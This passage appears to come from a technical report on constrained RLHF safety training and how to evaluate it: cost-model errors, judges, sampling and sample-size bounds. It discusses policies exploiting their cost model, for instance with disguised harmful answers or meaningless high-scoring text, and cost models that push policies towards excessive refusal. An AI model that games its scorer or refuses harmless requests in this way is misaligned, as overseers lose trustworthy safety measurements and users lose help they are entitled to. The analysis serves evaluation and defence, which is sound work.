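|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 94 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF | New classifier | 786 | 72 |
| New policy | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 13 |
| New policy | New classifier | 898 | 56 |

Safe RLHF's cost model wrongly flagged at least 628 safe responses to these prompts. Experts confirmed as safe 714 of the Safe RLHF responses that the new classifier had passed, and the cost model could have passed at most 86 of those. On XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution about harmless requests, human judges gave the Safe RLHF policy's responses a score of 0.89, while the cost model gave them 0.07.

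These figures come from a competitor and are hard to reconcile with other results. The cost model from the first round rated over 90% of Beaver-v1's responses safe on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, which resemble the training prompts. Pandit and colleagues chose prompts full of sensitive words and indirect requests, which may explain much of the difference. A mismatch in how they ran or scaled the older model could also explain some of it.

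The new classifier makes the more worrying kind of error, which is missing harmful responses. On the policy trained against it, it flagged 102 responses and passed 898, of which 56 were harmful. Even if all 102 flagged responses were harmful, it missed 56 of 158, or at least 35%. By the formula for missed harms, that raises the permitted harmful share by half. The 92% agreement with human judgement that Pandit and colleagues report is consistent with this miss rate, because most responses were safe and easy to pass.

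The classifier's miss rate was at least 25% on the Safe RLHF policy, which had not been trained against it. Both miss rates being compared are lower limits, so the comparison does not establish that training against the classifier raised its miss rate.

Results from Peng and colleagues allow a rough comparison between GPT-4 and Safe RLHF's first cost model. Before safety training, GPT-4 rated 1.4 times as many of Alpaca-7B's responses unsafe as the cost model did. The ratio was 5.2 after Safe RLHF and 7.1 after RePO, both of which optimise against that cost model. It was 2.1 after SACPO, which trains on harm rankings without the cost model. Policies that exploit the cost model's errors would produce this pattern. But GPT-4 and the cost model mostly scored responses to different prompts, and the ratio would also rise as the policies became safer if GPT-4 were a strict judge that objected to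 a fixed share of all answers.

Peng and colleagues also mention that policies can drift into meaningless text that scores well with the reward and cost models. They scale the two signals to prevent this. Such text is harmless and easy to spot, but it shows that a policy of this size can find outputs very unlike anything the annotators judged.

An advantage measured by a cost model can also hold up on new prompts. When Chittepu and colleagues tested their policies on HarmBench with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the versions weighted towards the tail, including CVaR, won more comparisons with Safe RLHF than they lost. But most of those leads were small compared with the variation between seeds.

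### Retraining on the new policy's responses

The most direct remedy is to label the trained policy's responses and fit a new cost model to those labels. Safe RLHF does this in each of its three rounds. Exploitation makes errors easier to find because they appear more often. At λ/β = 5 in the table's example, the disguised answer makes up 60% of responses, and annotators would notice it at once. At λ/β = 0.5, it makes up only 1.6%. Errors that the policy has not yet exploited hardly appear at all, and the next round of training may exploit them.

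The fall in harmful responses over the three rounds is consistent with retraining having worked, but it is unknown how much of the fall, if any, was due to retraining.

The cost model can also be retrained while the policy trains. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) first fits a cost model to existing comparisons, then fine-tunes it as the policy changes so that its scores keep the same meaning. The experiments covered simulated control and driving, and allowed every method 20,000 queries for learning the constraint. Collecting feedback in those settings is cheaper than having people read answers about weapons or self-harm.

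### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

A developer can train several cost models and treat their disagreement as a sign of error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three existing ways to combine reward models: take the mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. It argues for replacing the single score with a probability distribution over scores, and derives from that distribution one adjusted reward for the usual KL-penalised objective. Because a higher cost is worse, a cautious developer combining cost models would instead take the highest score or add a multiple of the variance to the mean.

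*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of several cost estimates in simulated control tasks, so that one low estimate cannot make an action look safe. The paper describes this as a heuristic. The system was also more conservative in the task with the largest prediction error.

Taking the highest score from several cost models helps less when the models make the same mistakes. If each of four models independently misses a given harm 10% of the time, all four miss it once in 10,000 times. But if each also independently raises a false alarm on 10% of safe responses, at least one model flags 34% of them, which pushes the policy towards refusal. Cost models that share annotators, training examples and a starting network will also share many of their errors. If all four score a harmful response too low because it opens with a warning, the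 highest score is still too low.

Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles and pessimism reduced overoptimisation of reward models. They also describe a 2023 theoretical result by Zhu and others that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, as long as the comparisons cover the relevant responses. That condition is hard to meet for harms that no annotator has yet seen.

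### Limiting how far the policy moves

A larger KL coefficient β lowers λ/β, which reduces exploitation of the cost model's errors but also weakens the penalty on correctly scored harms. In the example with normal distributions, halving λ/β to 0.25 cuts the hidden error from 4.5 points to 2.25 but raises the true average cost from +1.5 to +5.5.

Gao and colleagues found that, in their setting, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and at the same distance, the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. If it carries over to costs, the KL penalty is a useful limit on distance, but the policy's actual safety at a given distance depends on the quality of the cost model.

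Choosing the best of a few samples moves the policy very little. By the formula Gao and colleagues use, best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10, compared with about 3.1 for the shift in the normal example. Best-of-10 sampling with a cost model, as Pandit and colleagues used it, therefore leaves less room to exploit the cost model's errors, though Gao and colleagues caution against comparing KL divergences between different methods.

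### Error terms in the PD-DPO guarantee

Du and colleagues include scorer error in their bound on how far PD-DPO can violate the constraint. One group of terms accounts for error in estimating the current policy's cost, which shrinks with more responses checked and more human verdicts on each. Another accounts for error in the reward and cost functions learned from comparisons. This error is large for responses that the comparisons do not cover, and Du and colleagues average it over the responses of the policies that the algorithm trains, as the decomposition at the start of this section requires.

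The bound also indicates why high costs are hard to learn. The error from comparisons includes a factor of about e^c + e^(−c) + 2, where c is the largest possible cost. This factor is about 150 for c = 5 and about 22,000 for c = 10. When judges agree almost unanimously that one response is worse, further comparisons give little information about how much worse it is.

The version of the algorithm that collects new comparisons adds a bonus for responses that existing data cover poorly, so that the policy tries them and people can judge them. Pessimism instead steers the policy away from these responses. A developer could reasonably use the bonus while collecting data under supervision and use pessimistic scores for the model released to users.

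In the theoretical version of PD-DPO, human verdicts on the current policy's responses set λ, so the scorer's errors do not feed back into it. If the policy began producing a harm that the scorer underestimates, λ would still rise because people would label those responses unsafe. The experiments did not use such verdicts, so they do not test this advantage.

Having people label responses at every update would be expensive, but a developer could do so at a few checkpoints. If 3% of a policy's responses are harmful, 1,000 fresh labels would be enough to estimate that share to within about one percentage point.

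## Testing whether the trained model is safe enough

Training under an expected-cost constraint gives a developer one measure of safety, the average cost that the cost model assigned to responses on the training prompts. The developer needs better evidence than this to decide whether to release the model, and most of it has to come from new responses not used in training.

### The unsafe rate and the worst responses

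Any report should give the unsafe rate alongside the average cost, because a model with a low average cost can still produce many unsafe responses. The Llama baseline of Peng and colleagues had an average cost of −6.92, yet almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe.

The unsafe rate counts a crude insult the same as a usable plan for an attack, so a developer should also report the average cost of the worst 1% of responses. Someone should read those responses too, because the scores are a poor measure of how serious a harm is. The worst 1% of 1,000 responses is only ten, so their average cost is a rough estimate. If costs within that tail have a standard deviation of 6, the standard error of the average is about 1.9 points, and it takes 10,000 responses to bring that down to 0.6.

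### Results by kind of prompt

A model can have a low overall harmful rate and still handle one kind of request badly. Dai and colleagues wrote evaluation prompts for 14 categories of harm but report a single harmful rate for Beaver-v3, 2.45%, across the whole set. If the prompts were split evenly between the categories, a model could have that rate while failing on about 34% of the prompts in one category and none in the others.

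Peng and colleagues break down their results by prompt set. They had GPT-4o judge responses to 100 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, which resemble the training prompts, and to four sets of prompts from other sources. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o rated safe for models based on Alpaca-7B.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Before safety training | Safe RLHF | SACPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
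| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 48.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| Malicious instructions | 100 | 15.5% | 66.3% | 61.2% | 84.7% |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Hateful speech | 178 | 19.8% | 42.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Physical safety | 100 | 16.0% | 22.0% | 33.0% | 49.0% |

Safe RLHF raised the safe rate by about 51 points on malicious instructions but by only 6 on physical safety. One of the physical safety prompts asks for a reason to hold soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque. A model that has learned to refuse criminal requests may still comply with this one, because refusing it requires recognizing that the advice itself is harmful.

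The breakdown also changes which method looks safer. Over all the prompts, GPT-4o rated SACPO safer than Safe RLHF, by 59.50% to 51.16%. On the prompts that resemble the training data, Safe RLHF was ahead by 12 points. The overall ranking depends on how many prompts each set contains, so a developer who looked only at the totals would be choosing a method based on an arbitrary mix of prompts.

### A judge that took no part in training

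The cost model used in training is the least reliable available test of the trained model's safety, because the policy has had the chance to learn to exploit its errors. The effect seems large in Peng and colleagues' evaluation of the Alpaca-based Safe RLHF model, where the cost model rated 90.58% of responses safe and GPT-4o rated 51.16% safe.

Most of that gap comes from the prompts. The cost model scored only responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, while more than 80% of the prompts GPT-4o judged came from the four other sets. On the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o rated 81% of responses safe, so the two judges differ by about 10 points on familiar prompts, and harder prompts account for the other 30. The 10-point difference is uncertain, because the margin of error with 100 prompts is about 8 points either way. The two judges nearly agree on the Llama baseline, at 76.74% and 73%.

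This also weakens the evidence that the policies exploited the cost model. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts alone, GPT-4o judged responses unsafe only 2.0 times as often as the cost model did after Safe RLHF and 1.5 times as often after RePO, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 times when the two rates came from different prompts. The ratio was 1.6 for SACPO, which did not train against that cost model.

The 30 points due to harder prompts are still a problem for anyone relying on the cost model. Peng and colleagues did not use it on the four outside sets because they doubted it would be accurate on such data, so the 90.58% figure does not cover the prompts on which the policy did worst.

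An independent judge can also mislead if its instructions mix safety with other qualities, so a safety test should ask it about harm alone. GPT-4o's instructions, like those that Dai and colleagues used, rewarded helpfulness as well as safety, and a response counted as safe only if it scored above 5 out of 10. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o rated 86% of RePO's responses safe on the Llama model and 73% of Safe RLHF's. But when it had to weigh harmlessness, helpfulness and detail together, with priority for harmlessness, each method won 42% of the comparisons.

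*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) adds that automated judges have biases specific to particular models and attacks. A developer can correct for a judge's errors by having people label a sample of the responses. Let t be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, u the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake, and f the share of all responses that it flags. The true harmful share is then

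p = (f − u) / (t − u).

If a judge catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and it flags 5% of all responses, the true share of harmful responses is about 3.8%. If it wrongly flags 4% of harmless responses instead, the true share is only 1.3%. The corrected share is therefore no more accurate than the estimate of the false-positive rate, and the correction becomes unreliable for rare harms. If one response in 10,000 is harmful and the false-positive rate is 2%, the judge raises about 200 false alarms for each harmful response, and people have to read the flagged responses to find the harmful one.

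### Sampling as users will

The plots of reward against cost by Dai and colleagues show one greedy response per prompt, although they sampled responses at a temperature of 1.2 during training. If the policy refuses a request 70% of the time and gives a dangerous answer 30% of the time, and the two answers start with different words, greedy search always produces the refusal and the plot shows one safe point. Greedy search can also overstate the risk, since a dangerous answer with a probability of 60% would appear as a certainty. After safety training, though, harmful answers are less likely than safe ones on most prompts, so greedy search hides them.

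The choice of temperature matters even above zero. If a word that leads into a harmful answer competes with a single alternative and has a 1% chance of being sampled at a temperature of 1, its chance is 0.14% at 0.7 and 2.1% at 1.2, about a fifteenfold difference. A test at a lower temperature than the product uses will therefore miss harms that users see.

Greedy search is the most common setup in tests of how well language models resist attack, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. Models that look robust in these tests may still produce harmful content in a substantial share of responses under more realistic sampling. Drawing many responses to each prompt avoids this problem, but counting the prompts that produce at least one harmful response gives the same weight to a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries as to one that fails half the time. Developers should therefore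 also record the failure rate for each prompt.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that sampling only one to three responses per prompt understates the risk, and that failures occurred even at a temperature of 0. A model at temperature 0 should always give the same answer, but small rounding differences between runs can change which word it ranks highest.

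One *sampled* response per prompt gives a fair estimate of the overall unsafe rate if there are many prompts. It cannot show which prompts sometimes fail, and this matters when a user asks again after a refusal.

### How many responses a claim needs

If a model gives a harmful response with probability p, the chance that n independent responses contain none is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. If none of the n responses is harmful, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

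| Rate to rule out | Responses needed, with no failures | Harmful responses at that rate in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 10 |

A service that gives ten million responses a day would produce a one-in-a-million output about ten times a day. If a test of n responses finds no harmful ones, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful responses is about 3/n. A single harmful response raises that bound to about 4.7/n, so finding one among 3,000 supports only a rate below about 1 in 630.

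The bound also loosens when the judge misses harmful responses. If the judge catches a share t of them, the bound becomes 3/(nt). The classifier of Pandit and colleagues missed at least 35% of the harmful responses from the policy trained against it. With that judge, 3,000 responses with none flagged would support a rate below about 1 in 650, not 1 in 1,000.

Human judges become expensive as the number of labels grows. Dai and colleagues estimate that their crowdworkers earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour. At one minute per response, wages would come to about $400 for 3,000 labels and between $350,000 and $450,000 for three million. People can check a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000 directly, but few developers will pay them to check a rate of 1 in a million.

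The responses must also be independent, and repeated answers to the same prompt are not. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. A test with 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of the bad ones, and drawing 30 responses to each prompt doesn't reduce that chance. In that case, the 3,000 clean responses would look like evidence for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 when the true rate is 1 in 100.

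### Estimating rates too low to sample

Some recent methods estimate rare failures from fewer responses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. They find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries tested, and use the trend to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times as many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points to a weakness in this kind of forecast. Measuring each query's probability of harm by sampling takes many responses, so Jones and colleagues substituted the probability of one fixed, hand-written response.

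*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful responses. The researchers steer a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose a harmful response comes up once in 100,000 samples, and steering makes it 1,000 times as likely. Then 10,000 samples from the copy contain about 100 harmful responses, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Without steering, 10,000 samples would probably contain none.

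Both methods help find problems, but neither is a sound basis for declaring a model safe. A forecast can fail if deployment brings a new kind of query, and importance sampling will usually miss harms that the steered copy hardly ever produces.

### Prompts chosen to provoke harm

All these rates are averages over some distribution of prompts, but an attacker doesn't draw prompts from that distribution. A model that gives harmful responses to 1 in 1,000 ordinary prompts can fail every time on particular prompts if they make up no more than 1 in 1,000 of the ordinary ones, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. The high-confidence test in HC-RLHF has the same limitation.

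Attackers can also try again. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* cites work in which sampling many responses was enough to jailbreak a model, sometimes without changing the harmful prompt.

The published results fit this reasoning. Models trained under an expected-cost constraint have generally done worse on prompts written to provoke harm than on ordinary test prompts, and so have models trained under stricter constraints. Developers therefore need people to attack the finished model and change their approach as they learn what works. The rule of 3/n doesn't apply to such a test, because the attackers' prompts are not a random sample. Developers should report how many people tried, for how long, and what they found.

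Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model generates a response. If a product has such checks, the developer should test the model with them to see what users will encounter, and without them to see what happens when a check fails.

### The scale of the evidence

These experiments used policies with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them almost entirely on single-turn chat. Dai and colleagues worked with models that were already a generation old when they published, and they expected a newer starting model to perform better.

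The sample-size arithmetic holds for a model of any size, but the unsafe rates and the ranking of the methods do not carry over. A larger model may recognise harmful requests more reliably, but its harmful answers are more likely to be correct and usable, so the same unsafe rate could mean much more serious harm. Long conversations need separate tests because a user can split a harmful request into several turns that each look innocent.

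### A verdict on an invented model

Suppose a developer trains a chat model with a threshold of −3 and tests it on 10,000 prompts sampled at random from ordinary users' questions, generating one response to each at the deployment temperature. People label enough responses to correct the independent judge's errors and read the 100 responses with the highest costs.

| Measurement | Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
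|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −9 | The model meets its constraint on these prompts with six points to spare | A low harmful share: with safe responses at −12 and harmful ones at +20, this average allows 9.4% |
| Unsafe rate (cost model) | 1.5% | The cost model recognises about one response in 67 as harmful | Any claim about harms that the cost model misses |
| Worst 1% (cost model) | +11 on average; nine responses contain usable dangerous instructions | At least about 1 response in 1,100 does grave harm | A limit on grave harms that score low |
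| Independent judge, corrected | 4% | The true harmful share is more than twice the cost model's figure | Safety against people who are trying to provoke harm |

Although the model has met its constraint, the developer should not release it to the public. At ten million responses a day, it would give about 400,000 harmful answers, including about 9,000 sets of usable dangerous instructions. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because it would reduce a score that misses more than half of the harm. The developer should first retrain the cost model on the harmful responses it missed. If the next version gives no dangerous instructions in a new test of 10,000 responses, the developer can claim a rate below about 3 in 10,000 on ordinary questions, which would still allow up to 3,000 such answers a day.
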